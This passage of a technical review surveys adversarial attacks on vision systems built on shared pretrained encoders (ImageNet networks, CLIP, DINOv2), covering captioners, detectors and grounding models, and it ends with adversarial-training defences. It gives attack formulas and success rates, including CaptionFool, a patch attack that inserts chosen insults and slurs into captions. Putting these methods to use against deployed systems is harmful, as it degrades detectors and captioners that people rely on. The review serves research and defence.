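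As expected, Ban and Dong found that attacking lower layers worked better on the fine-tuned networks, while attacking middle layers worked best on ImageNet. When they added the upper three of five blocks to the attack on the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 and gave them most of the weight, the average error on the ten tasks fell from 72.6% to 62.4%.

They offer a second explanation, the similarity of gradients from one picture to the next. Successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for their attack on the ResNet-101, compared with nearly zero for the attacks on the label. A direction that works on many ImageNet pictures should also work on pictures from another dataset. This is consistent with the success of their own attack, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the others. The momentum version of the label attack had the lowest similarity on both SimCLRv2 networks, yet it was the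 best of the older attacks after fine-tuning.

More fine-tuning did not necessarily give more protection. On STL10, after five passes over the data, a network correctly classified 95.4% of clean pictures and 55.0% of perturbed ones. By the nineteenth pass, accuracy on clean pictures had risen by 1.6 points, but accuracy on perturbed pictures had fallen to 29.0%. This suggests that fine-tuning does not simply erase the attack. Perhaps the upper layers adapted to the small dataset and became easier to disrupt, while the lower layers still passed on the disturbance. Ban and Dong showed this trade-off on only two datasets, so it may not be general.

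Builders can also change how they fine-tune. In Ban and Dong's tests, adversarial training during fine-tuning held the ResNet-50's average error to about 30%. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) also applies its defense at this stage, since a builder who downloads an extractor cannot control how it was pretrained.

### What helps an attacker to know

An attacker may know something about the target besides its extractor. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested which details matter. They took 21 public extractors, all pretrained without labels, and built 352 classifiers from them. The classifiers differed in three ways:

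- the dataset, which was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds or flowers
- the tuning mode, which either trained every weight or kept the extractor frozen
- the depth of the new head, which had one layer or three

Arakelyan and colleagues used each classifier in turn as the target and the others built from the same extractor as surrogates, which they call proxy models. For example, a surrogate with the same tuning mode as the target but a different dataset represents an attacker who knows the mode and has to guess the dataset. They count about 20,000 comparisons. With roughly 16 classifiers per extractor, there are only about 5,000 pairs of surrogate and target, so they probably counted each pair once for each of several attacks.

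Attacks fell furthest below their white-box success rate when the surrogate's tuning mode (frozen or fully tuned) differed from the target's, less when its dataset differed, and least when the depth of its head differed. Frozen targets were easy to fool, with success rates close to those of a white-box attack. Fully tuned targets were much harder to attack through a surrogate, and knowing their dataset or head depth hardly helped.

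This makes sense in terms of J, which two classifiers share if both keep the same extractor frozen. If the attacker fine-tunes a surrogate, its extractor ends up with weights that no other model has, and the target's extractor may have changed in a different way.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack with no surrogate head. Like TransRPN, it changes the picture so that its features point in a different direction from those of the clean picture x:

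maximise over δ:  1 − cos( f(x), f(x + δ) )

This attack beat nearly all the surrogates. It reportedly worked regardless of dataset, depth or tuning mode, and was often nearly as effective as a white-box attack.

That seems to conflict with Ban and Dong, who found that high layers were a poor target after fine-tuning. But Arakelyan and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each picture, which can push its features much further than a universal perturbation, a single pattern made for all pictures. A large push may survive even if fine-tuning cancels part of it. Neither group tried a low-layer attack computed separately for each picture. That test would show whether the advice to attack low layers applies beyond universal perturbations.

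Arakelyan and colleagues say the feature attack beats a strong black-box method given a sizeable query budget, but they allowed that method 10 queries per picture. They say black-box methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

They also conclude that knowing the extractor's weights is worth at least as much as knowing everything about the target except its weights. To test this, they trained pairs of classifiers with the same settings but different batch sizes, and used one of each pair to attack the other. Both classifiers in each pair started from the same public ResNet-50, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights had the original extractor too. The test therefore shows only that, for this one extractor, building a close copy of the target gave no advantage over attacking the public extractor directly.

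Their definition of success also counts any wrong label, including ordinary mistakes. A targeted attack therefore succeeds even if the target classifier gives a label the attacker didn't choose, so their finding that targeted and untargeted attacks behave alike is little evidence about whether an attacker can control the label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a stricter rule for attacks from a public encoder on unknown classifiers, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the expected label.

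### Frozen transformers that detect generated pictures

Whether an extractor is frozen or fine-tuned matters more as networks grow. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) points out that fully fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computation and storage, and that builders can get similar accuracy by freezing the pretrained weights and training small added modules. These systems still contain the public weights unchanged, although the added modules may alter the features.

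Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, studied a current use of frozen extractors, the detection of AI-generated images. These detectors label each picture real or fake and draw no boxes, so the task is again classification. With only two labels, any wrong label is the one the attacker wants. They attacked detectors built on three frozen vision transformers (CLIP's image encoder, Swin and DINOv2), each with a small two-layer head.

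The attacker knows the extractor and its weights but not the head, so the first step is to train a substitute for the head. One linear layer takes the image features. Another takes CLIP's text features for the sentences "The image is real" and "The image is fake". Training moves each picture's output v towards the output t for the correct sentence and away from the output t′ for the other one. The attacker then freezes these layers and changes the picture by at most 8 of 255 levels:

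maximise over δ:  ‖v − t‖ − ‖v − t′‖

On CLIP and Swin, this attack fooled the detector on almost every picture it had previously classified correctly, as did a white-box attack. On DINOv2, it succeeded on a little over half, again not far behind the white-box attack. Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to smoother features, but they didn't test this. Alternatively, 14 gradient steps may have been too few, since a white-box attack normally defeats an undefended network.

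They also ran the feature attack of Arakelyan and colleagues, which uses no head. It fooled the CLIP and Swin detectors on only about half of the pictures and the DINOv2 detector on fewer than a third. Pushing the features away from their original direction may leave a fake picture on the "fake" side of the boundary, and the substitute head gives the push a useful direction. In the earlier result, surrogate heads usually weakened the attack, but many of those surrogates were trained on a different dataset or had fine-tuned extractors.

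The paper's title is a slight overstatement, because the attacker also needs to know the task and have examples of it. Only a hundred real and a hundred fake pictures were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time against the CLIP detector, and the depth of the detector's head made almost no difference. When the attacker trained on pictures from another source, the success rate fell to roughly five in six. When the attacker also didn't know how the builder had augmented the training data, it fell to about seven in ten.

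Musso and colleagues then tested the perturbations on detectors with a different extractor, a control that many earlier studies of shared extractors lacked. The success rate fell to just over 50% between CLIP and Swin, and to about 10% when DINOv2 was the target. The task and head design stayed the same, so most of the near-perfect success on CLIP and Swin depended on using the target's own extractor. They leave fine-tuned detectors to future work.

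### How far this applies to object detectors and captioners

The results so far all come from classifiers, but Ban and Dong briefly describe two other tests in an appendix. The first used an object detector with a ResNet-50 extractor, pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and then fine-tuned on COCO. The strongest version of the attack left it with 26.5 mAP. They give no clean score, but the weakest older attack left 34.2, so the detector probably lost at least eight points, though it still worked. Lu, Jia and colleagues had reduced detectors to a few points of mAP using classifiers that shared no weights with them, but they used a separate perturbation for each picture and a slightly larger budget.

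The second test was segmentation with a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, the method that had looked most vulnerable in classification. The attack left a mean IoU of 39.4, while the older attacks left 40.6 to 42.7. These results suggest that an attack which ruins a fine-tuned classifier may do much less damage to a system that makes many local predictions. Ban and Dong say the experiments show great transferability across tasks, but the numbers support that claim less well.

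The size of the head is one likely reason for the difference. A classifier adds one to three layers, and the attack succeeds if it causes a single wrong label. An object detector can still find an object from any one of many overlapping regions, and a caption decoder may use parts of the features that a small classifier does not use.

Training may also change the extractor more. Show and Tell named colours better after joint training, which suggests that its features had come to represent different things. That change should make (J′ − J)δ larger than a short fine-tuning run on pet photographs would. The STL10 result is a reason not to assume that longer training makes a system safer, but that experiment used ten labels and a small head.

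The original VGG16 versions of Faster R-CNN and DenseCap kept the four lowest convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning, so a perturbation aimed at those layers would act on the same weights the attacker had downloaded. Low-layer attacks could therefore be more reliable against such systems than against a fully tuned classifier, at least until the perturbation's effect reaches the layers that fine-tuning changed.

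The effect of fine-tuning on attacks against captioners is largely unmeasured. Chaturvedi and Garain do not report how much less well Mimic and Fool worked with the original weights. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked captioners and object detectors directly, but they started from CLIP's encoders instead of networks trained on ImageNet. Show and Tell's training schedule would allow a clean test. At the end of its first stage, the decoder is trained and the extractor still has its public weights. Running the same adversarial pictures through the captioner at that point, and again after joint training, would show how much of the attack's effect the second stage removes.

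## 2024 to 2026: transformers and CLIP image encoders

Many newer captioners and detectors take their features from CLIP or from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, instead of from an ImageNet classifier. This has not made them hard to attack. Perturbations computed using only CLIP's image encoder can make a captioner with the same encoder produce captions almost unrelated to the image. But these perturbations barely affect models with other encoders, and an attack that ruins CLIP's own output has surprisingly little effect on a detector fine-tuned from CLIP.

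### What replaced the ImageNet classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs a single vector. OpenAI trained the public version on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. For a batch of such pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture i and text j, multiplied by a learned scale. Training lowers

loss = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

for every picture, and a matching loss for every text. Each picture's vector ends up closer to the vector of its own text than to those of the others.

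CLIP therefore has no fixed list of categories and no last layer to remove. In zero-shot classification, a user writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Image-text retrieval uses the same similarities to find the caption that fits a picture or the picture that fits a caption. Researchers now usually test attacks on CLIP with these two tasks, much as they once tested attacks on an ImageNet classifier with its labels.

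DINOv2 uses no text. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) say it can serve many tasks without fine-tuning, especially detailed ones such as segmentation and depth estimation, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is. They trace the practice of reusing one network to the ImageNet classifiers and worry that a single perturbation could now disrupt many applications at once.

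Object detectors have moved away from ImageNet more slowly. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) attacks nine detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the transformer-based Deformable DETR, with a ResNet-50 backbone by default. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025) attacks twelve detection transformers whose backbones range from ResNets to EVA, a general vision model with more than a billion parameters. ResNet backbones, and most of the larger ones, normally start from weights trained on ImageNet or its larger version. In detection, "transformer" often describes only the part that predicts the boxes. DETR, for example, puts a transformer on top of a ResNet.

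### Turning a transformer's attention away

A vision transformer turns each patch of the picture into a vector called a token. In every layer, each token collects information from the others through a weighted average. The weights form an attention matrix:

A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )

The layer computes Q and K, two sets of vectors of length d, from the tokens, and row r of A holds the weights that token r gives to all the tokens. Attention is part of the feature extractor in these encoders, whereas it was part of the head in the question answering models attacked in 2017. Anyone who downloads the encoder can therefore compute how a change to the picture would shift the attention weights.

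Silva and colleagues take the attention matrix of the last layer for the clean picture, A, and for the altered picture, A′, and lower their overlap:

attention loss = Σ over heads of [ 1/(N − 1)² · Σᵣ Σ꜀ A(r, c) · A′(r, c) ]

Each layer has several attention matrices, called heads, which are unrelated to the head of a captioner or detector. N is the number of tokens, and the sums leave out one extra token that summarises the whole picture. Suppose one patch's row in an attention matrix gives three patches the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The row's overlap with itself is 0.54. If the weights become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the altered picture, the overlap falls to 0.18. The attack thus moves attention from the patches that had the most weight to those that had the least.

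A second loss uses the Euclidean distance between the encoder's outputs for the clean and altered pictures. The formula as printed would minimise this distance and so pull the two outputs together. It probably has a sign error, because the attack works and the paper describes it as pushing the outputs apart. The combined attack rescales the two losses at every step so that neither dominates. It runs for 250 steps and needs no label, text or head.

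For classification and retrieval, the table gives the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded with a perturbation budget of 2 levels out of 255. For the other tasks, it gives the system's score after an attack with a budget of 8 levels. CIDEr is another measure of how closely a caption matches human ones. For depth, a higher number means a larger error.

| Task and measure | Encoder | Clean | Attention loss | Output loss | Both |
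|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 classification, success | ViT-B/16 | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Finding a COCO caption, success | CLIP ViT-B/16 | – | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy | CLIP ViT-B/16 | not reported | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| COCO captions from BLIP-2, CIDEr | CLIP ViT-L | 1.291 | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.072 |
| Segmentation, mean IoU | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
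| Depth, error | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

The captioning result is especially relevant to systems with a shared extractor. Silva and colleagues computed the perturbations on CLIP's encoder alone and gave the pictures to BLIP-2, a captioner that joins an image encoder to a language model. BLIP-2 is designed to work with a frozen encoder, so it probably contained the same weights as the public CLIP model. BLEU-4 fell from .373 to .056 and METEOR from .282 to .088. In the transfer tests of Chen and colleagues, captions that had little to do with the original scene still scored about .066 and .110, respectively. The reference captions differ, so the comparison is rough, but BLIP-2's captions seem to have had almost nothing to do with the pictures. One just repeated that the picture was a black and white image.

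Two older attacks on CLIP, Co-Attack and SGA, did much less damage to the same captioner, BLIP-2. Both push CLIP's vector for a picture away from the vector of the matching text. When SGA changed only the picture, by at most 2 levels, CLIP failed to rank a correct caption first for 97% of COCO pictures. With a budget of 8 levels, SGA lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr only from 1.291 to 0.881. The comparison isn't exact, because the retrieval tests used a smaller CLIP encoder than the captioning tests. Retrieval depends on one summary vector, whereas a captioner like BLIP-2 reads the features of all the patches, so an attack can spoil the vector while leaving much of the patch information intact. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017, when perturbations that always changed the classifier's label often failed to put the target word in the caption.

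Silva and colleagues conclude that attention matters most for detailed tasks such as captioning and segmentation, while the final output matters most for tasks that need only a general understanding of the image. The table fits this, though the difference for depth nearly disappears with a smaller version of DINOv2, where the errors were 1.50 and 1.44. An attack computed through the depth model's head was far stronger than the encoder-only attacks, with errors of 2.60 and 2.74 on the two versions. For segmentation, the encoder-only attack did as much damage as one computed through the head.

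These attacks worked poorly on other encoders. When Silva and colleagues made perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested retrieval on other models, the combined attack succeeded on 2.4% of pictures with ALBEF and 5.5% with TCL, two image-text models with their own transformer encoders, and on 6.4% with a ResNet-101 version of CLIP. The fear that one perturbation could disrupt every application is therefore well founded for applications that share an encoder's weights, but this attack gives little evidence that it extends to others.

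Stronger attacks do transfer between encoders. *Transform to Transfer*, a 2026 attack on retrieval, changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels and replaces one word of each caption. When made on CLIP's transformer, the attack succeeded on 81.0% of pictures with ALBEF and 95.2% with the convolutional CLIP. The best earlier attack reached 46.0% and 78.5%. Because the captions were changed too, these figures are hard to compare with those for attacks that change only the picture. Success rates also depend heavily on the test conditions, as SGA scored 22.4% on ALBEF in this comparison and 3.9% in the one by Silva and colleagues.

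### Seven patches that put a word in the caption

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) uses a universal perturbation to make a captioner produce a caption the attacker chooses. Attacks that scramble the encoder's output can spoil a caption, but they don't let the attacker choose a new one. The paper attacks only BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, and the method needs white-box access but not the captioner's training data.

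The attack alters only a few patches of the picture. It adapts Patch-Fool, an earlier attack on vision transformers that overwrites the patches to which the network pays most attention. Parekh runs BLIP on a small set of photographs, averages the encoder's attention over all heads and tokens, and lists the most attended patches in each photograph. The positions that recur most often become a fixed mask M. The attack then looks for one pattern δ that makes BLIP write the target in every photograph:

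minimise over δ:  Σ over photographs x of caption loss( x + M · δ, "a picture of a [target]" )

A second term, with a very small weight, uses the attention in the lower layers. After 150 steps, the pattern and its positions stay the same for every new picture.

BLIP takes pictures of 384 × 384 pixels and divides them into 24 rows of 24 patches. That makes 576 patches, and the usual figure of 577 seems to include the token that summarises the picture. Seven patches cover about 1.2% of the picture. Parekh tested each target on 50 COCO photographs and reports these average success rates:

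| Target | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Insults | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Slurs that a word filter might miss | 46% | 78% | 95% |

The averages don't quite match the results for the individual insults that Parekh lists, which average 93% with seven patches and 45% with three. Three patches never worked for "jerk" but worked on 76% of photographs for "twit".

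The attack looks more like a keyword attack than, as Parekh describes it, one that produces arbitrary target captions. The paper doesn't define success, and its examples include "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which contains the target word but not the target sentence. A few targets could also appear by chance. Parekh says the ordinary words are absent from COCO's captions, but "bottle" and "cake" are among the dataset's 80 object categories. Chance can't explain the 94% success rate for "embonpoint", a rare word for plumpness, so the attack clearly controls BLIP's output.

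The perturbation is small in area but probably easy to see. Patch-Fool sets no limit on the change within a patch, and one of the attacked captions ends "with a green dot", which may well describe the altered patches. A second version spreads the change over individual pixels to look more natural, but it has to alter between 20% and 35% of them. Parekh also claims that captions with slang can evade content filters, but reports no test of this on a filter.

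CaptionFool shows that an attacker no longer needs a separate perturbation for each photograph to put a chosen word in the caption. It provides little evidence about shared encoders, because the gradients pass through the caption decoder and Parekh leaves testing transfer to BLIP-2 and other captioners for future work.

### A detector that started as CLIP

Fine-tuning also makes attacks harder when the attacker has only the public encoder. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer in both directions between CLIP and DenseCLIP, a detector whose ResNet-50 started with CLIP's weights and was then trained further for detection. The attacks used 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels. The last column shows how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first.

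| Perturbation computed on | DenseCLIP, mAP | CLIP, retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean pictures) | 24.0 | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1% |
| Both at once, with the losses added | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| First DenseCLIP, then CLIP (MT-AdvCLIP) | 5.1 | 0.2% |

Each attack made the model it was generated from fail almost completely but had little effect on the other. The two models have the same design and starting weights, so this is strong evidence that sharing these does not guarantee transfer once a builder has fine-tuned the extractor for a different task. Lu, Jia and colleagues had done far more damage to a Faster R-CNN with PGD perturbations from an unrelated classifier, but they allowed perturbations twice as large and used ten times as many steps, which may have mattered more than the choice of network.

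Liu and colleagues say that perturbations from detailed tasks such as detection and segmentation often transfer better than those from coarser tasks, but their detection results show the opposite. The detector lost 15.8% of its mAP under perturbations made on CLIP, while CLIP lost only 9.0% of its retrieval score under perturbations made on the detector. Elsewhere, they call attacks from the detector largely ineffective against CLIP. For segmentation, they report only results for attacks that use both models, with no transfer results in either direction.

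Adding the two losses together failed because the detector's gradient drowned out CLIP's. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value. If the detection loss contributes +5 and the CLIP loss −1, the sum is positive, and the pixel moves as if CLIP weren't there. Rescaling the losses might have helped, as it did in the attack on attention, but Liu and colleagues chose to attack the models in turn. Their method, MT-AdvCLIP, first raises the detector's loss within a budget of 6 levels. It then adds up to 2 more levels that push CLIP's probabilities for candidate texts, p, away from their original values:

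δ₁ = the change of at most 6 levels that maximises  detection loss(x + δ)

δ₂ = the change of at most 2 levels that maximises  KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ₁ + δ) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. CLIP gets the smaller share because it is easier to fool. The attack removed 79% of the detector's mAP and over 99% of CLIP's retrieval score, though another table in the paper lists 90% for the detector with the same settings. With ZegCLIP, a segmentation model built on CLIP's ViT-B/16, it removed 75% of mean IoU and 92% of the retrieval score.

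The order of the two stages mattered. When a perturbation of 2 levels for CLIP came first and one of 6 levels for the detector came second, the attack on retrieval succeeded only 14.5% of the time, because the second stage overwrote the first. In the reverse order, a detector perturbation of 2 levels survived a CLIP stage of 6 levels much better, and the detector lost 61% of its mAP, or 40% according to the other table. This supports the claim that a perturbation aimed at a detector is harder to overwrite, which is narrower than the claim about transfer. MT-AdvCLIP computes gradients on both models, so its success doesn't show that a perturbation made on CLIP alone would carry over to the detector.

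### One pattern for other models and other tasks

In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang and Huang (2026) trained a universal perturbation, with a budget of 12 levels, on CLIP's ViT-B/16 so that images no longer matched their captions. They then added it to COCO images and had BLIP caption them, so both the model and the task differed from those used in training.

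To stop the pattern from fitting CLIP too closely, they combine three gradients at each step:

g̃ = g + 0.9 · g(past) + 0.1 · g(future)

The past gradient is carried over from the previous step, as in ordinary momentum. To get the future gradient, the attack takes one or more trial steps ahead, averages the gradients there, and returns to its starting point. This reduces the influence of directions that help only briefly. The full method also replaces a word in any text that accompanies the image.

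The new attack made BLIP's captions somewhat worse, lowering BLEU-4 from 39.3 to 32.4 and CIDEr from 131.4 to 106.6 (scores are multiplied by 100). Five other attacks using the same CLIP encoder lowered BLEU-4 less, to between 34.8 and 38.2. The new attack worked about as well with ALBEF in place of CLIP, lowering BLEU-4 to 32.7.

Zhang and Huang attribute the weak effect partly to the change of task. Retrieval needs an overall match between image and text, while captioning needs details, so the two rely on different features. This is reasonable, but the encoder also changed. The image part of the attack succeeded on only about 20% of retrieval queries when it was transferred from CLIP to ALBEF with the task unchanged. A 19% fall in CIDEr isn't obviously a weaker effect, although the two measures aren't equivalent. The attack of Silva and colleagues lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr by 94% with a smaller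 budget, but it perturbed each image separately and probably used the right encoder.

### Learning where to disturb a detector

An attacker with full access to a detector has no such difficulty. Yahn and colleagues built their attack, AFOG, to work on transformers and convolutional detectors alike. It splits the change to the picture into a perturbation P and a map A that scales it at every pixel:

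altered picture = clip( x + A ⊙ P )

The attack updates a perturbation P and an attention map A over 10 steps, with A starting at 1 everywhere. At each step, it computes a loss that grows as the detector's boxes and labels move away from those it gave the clean image. It then updates P by the sign of its gradient and A by a normalised gradient, so the map can grow where changes increase the loss most. Clipping keeps every change within 8 levels. The attention map is part of the attack rather than the detector, and the attack works just as well on detectors without attention.

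AFOG has two variants. One aims for an empty list of objects, so that detections vanish. The other treats every doubtful candidate box as certain, so that the detector reports many objects that aren't there. The table gives mAP on COCO for eight of the twelve detectors.

| Detector or backbone | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
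| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

ViTDet, which has a transformer backbone, and ConvNeXt, which has a convolutional one, fell to almost the same score. DETA and AlignDETR seem to resist the general attack, but both variants defeat them, so the general attack's loss is probably poorly suited to them. AFOG also lowered the scores of older detectors on Pascal VOC images, taking Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 2.4, SSD300 from 76.1 to 0.5 and YOLOv3 from 83.4 to 2.3. Dense Adversary Generation had already lowered the same Faster R-CNN to 3.6, with about a tenth of the distortion measured by l2 norm.

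The learned map is central to the method, but on most detectors it improves the attack by only about one point of mAP. Yahn and colleagues report an average improvement of 15% and a maximum of 31%, but these percentages compare scores that are already very low. The perturbation isn't very concentrated, since it changes about 97% of pixels, by more than four levels on average. The map can also focus on the wrong area. In one failure, it missed a fire hydrant in the foreground, and DETR still detected the hydrant.

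Yahn and colleagues also looked at DETR's attention. In the clean picture, a point on an elephant attends to the rest of the elephant. By the eighth step of the attack, it no longer does. They call this catastrophic forgetting, a term for new training erasing old knowledge. But the attack doesn't change the weights, so the detector would handle the next clean picture as before.

The AFOG paper claims an improvement of up to 83% over existing attacks. This figure compares AFOG, which had access to the target Swin-L model and reduced it to 7.3 mAP, with an attack computed on Faster R-CNN without access to the target, which left it at 42.3. The gap reflects the difference in access more than the difference between the attacks. The Faster R-CNN results are more useful as a measure of transfer. Perturbations made on that model with twice AFOG's budget left Swin detectors between 42 and 51 mAP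 and DETR between 13 and 29.

GALD, one of the attacks in their comparison, started from vision transformers trained as classifiers and left DETR at 20.6 mAP. If DETR's score on clean images in that test was also about 42, the attack halved its accuracy with perturbations made without a detector. Yahn and colleagues consider such attacks weak against detection transformers, but one such attack, a generator by Aich and colleagues, left DETR with almost no accuracy.

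### Sending the boxes into a corner

NumbOD, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, also needs full access, but it uses only the detector's final boxes and scores. It can therefore attack detectors with no region proposals. For each object, it selects the boxes that fit best, and separately the best-fitting boxes that also have the correct label. It then pulls the corners of all the selected boxes towards the top left corner of the picture, the point (0, 0), so that they shrink as they move. At the same time, it makes their contents look like background by lowering

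average over boxes of [ log p(correct class) − log p ]

A last part of the loss controls what kind of noise the attack adds. A wavelet transform separates the picture into a smooth version, φ(x), which holds the broad shapes, and fine detail, ψ(x), which holds edges and texture. If D measures the difference between two pictures, the attack lowers

D( φ(x), φ(x + δ) ) − D( ψ(x), ψ(x + δ) )

This keeps the shapes close to the original and changes mainly the detail, which is harder for people to see and, according to Zhou and colleagues, more important to the network.

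NumbOD, run for 50 steps with a budget of 8 levels, made all nine detectors fail on COCO. Faster R-CNN fell from 51.0 to 0.4 mAP, YOLOv5 from 53.3 to 0.6 and Deformable DETR from 60.8 to 1.7, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5. VFNet, a single-pass detector, had the highest score after the attack, at 5.5. AFOG's general attack left Deformable DETR at 4.8, apparently measured by COCO's stricter average over several IoU thresholds. NumbOD therefore appears to have done more damage to that detector, but it used five times as many steps.

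The two groups disagree about whether changing the background helps an attack. Zhou and colleagues consider it wasted effort, but the maps AFOG learned sometimes focused on background areas such as the sky above a boat. AFOG's evidence is more direct because NumbOD sorts noise by how fine it is, not by where it is in the image.

Zhou and colleagues rightly point out that a score near zero doesn't show whether an attack moved the boxes. A rival attack, LGP, lowered Faster R-CNN to 1.5 mAP on COCO, but in their example most of the boxes stayed on the objects and only the labels were wrong. Someone who needs to know where an obstacle is, but not what it is, might still be safe. Neither group reports how far the boxes moved.

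### Choosing the box for a phrase

In visual grounding, a model receives an image and a phrase such as "the man in the red hat" and must draw a box around the object the phrase describes. Multimodal language models can also do this, usually by writing the box's coordinates as text, so an attack on the box resembles an attack on a caption.

*Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes three goals for an attacker. An untargeted attack makes the boxes wrong in any way. An exclusive targeted attack makes the model return one chosen box for every phrase. A permuted targeted attack swaps the boxes among the objects, so that the phrase for a man returns his dog's box and the phrase for the dog returns the man's. The permuted attack is the hardest to notice because every box still encloses a real object, and it requires the attacker to control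 several answers with one altered image.

Zhang and Huang tested whether a universal perturbation from another model could disrupt grounding in a version of ALBEF built for that task, using phrases from the RefCOCO+ dataset. The table gives the model's accuracy on the validation set.

| Attack | What it changes | Made on CLIP | Made on ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Four older attacks | Picture | 48.5 to 50.5% | 45.5 to 48.2% |
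| C-PGC | Picture and one word | 41.6% | 39.2% |
| Zhang and Huang | Picture and one word | 32.9% | 31.6% |

Image-only attacks lowered scores by less than three points when made using CLIP and by at most six when made using ALBEF. Six points is a small drop for an attack made on the same model family as the target. However, universal perturbations are a weak kind of attack, and these were designed to disrupt retrieval rather than to move bounding boxes.

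The larger losses in the last two rows are hard to interpret because they depend on the changed word. If an attack replaces "hat" in "the man in the red hat", the phrase may no longer describe the right man, and even a perfect model would then draw the wrong box. Zhang and Huang don't report grounding results for attacks on the picture alone. In their retrieval tests on ALBEF, changing the word alone defeated 58% of searches for a picture, compared with 21% for perturbing the picture alone.

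They also tested transfer in the other direction, from grounding to retrieval. The full attack succeeded on 46.5% of ALBEF's searches for a caption when it was made on ALBEF with the grounding data, compared with 91.8% when it was made with ordinary captioned photographs. Changing the task and its data therefore roughly halved the success rate, even though the model family stayed the same and the attack could still replace a word.

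## Robust feature extractors as a defence, to 2026

Making a feature extractor robust partly protects the systems that share it from attacks that exploit it. Detectors that start from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier keep nearly half of their accuracy under attacks that leave ordinary detectors with almost none, and a robust CLIP encoder makes captioners much more resistant to small perturbations. Both kinds of system lose some accuracy on clean images, and careless fine-tuning can undo much of the protection.

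Vulnerability to adversarial attacks seems to come partly from the pretrained weights. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* that fine-tuned classifiers inherit this vulnerability from ordinary ImageNet networks, along with the features that make those networks accurate.

### Earlier adversarial training of detectors

Adversarial training means attacking a network while training it, and updating the weights θ on the attacked pictures:

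minimise over θ:  average over pictures x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; θ) ]

For a detector, L is the sum of a loss for wrong labels and a loss for badly placed boxes. Three earlier methods all started from ordinary ImageNet weights and differ mainly in how they handle the attacked pictures. MTD, by Zhang and Wang (2019), uses whichever of the two losses is larger for each object. CWAT, by Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), weights the objects by how many of each class a picture contains, so that many people in a picture don't outweigh a single dog. AARD, by Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), adds a discriminator trained to distinguish attacked pictures from clean ones.

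Li, Chen and Hu (2023), a different group from the one behind TransRPN, retested these defences in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. Earlier tests had used single-step attacks, or PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 8, an attack that starts from the clean picture can only change a pixel value by −8, 0 or 8. Li and colleagues used 20 steps of 2 levels, which also allows changes in between.

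The original AARD paper reported 41.5 mAP on Pascal VOC under an attack on the labels, but the defence scored 0.7 when the attack used smaller steps, slightly below an undefended detector. The discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so it missed attacks made up of several small updates.

The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 extractor on Pascal VOC, with a budget of 8 levels. The last column is for an attack on both labels and boxes, using CWAT's weighting.

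| Training | Extractor's starting weights | Clean | Attack on labels | Attack on boxes | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MTD | Ordinary | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| CWAT | Ordinary | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Plain adversarial training | Ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| MTD, new recipe | Robust | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
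| CWAT, new recipe | Robust | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |
| Plain, new recipe | Robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

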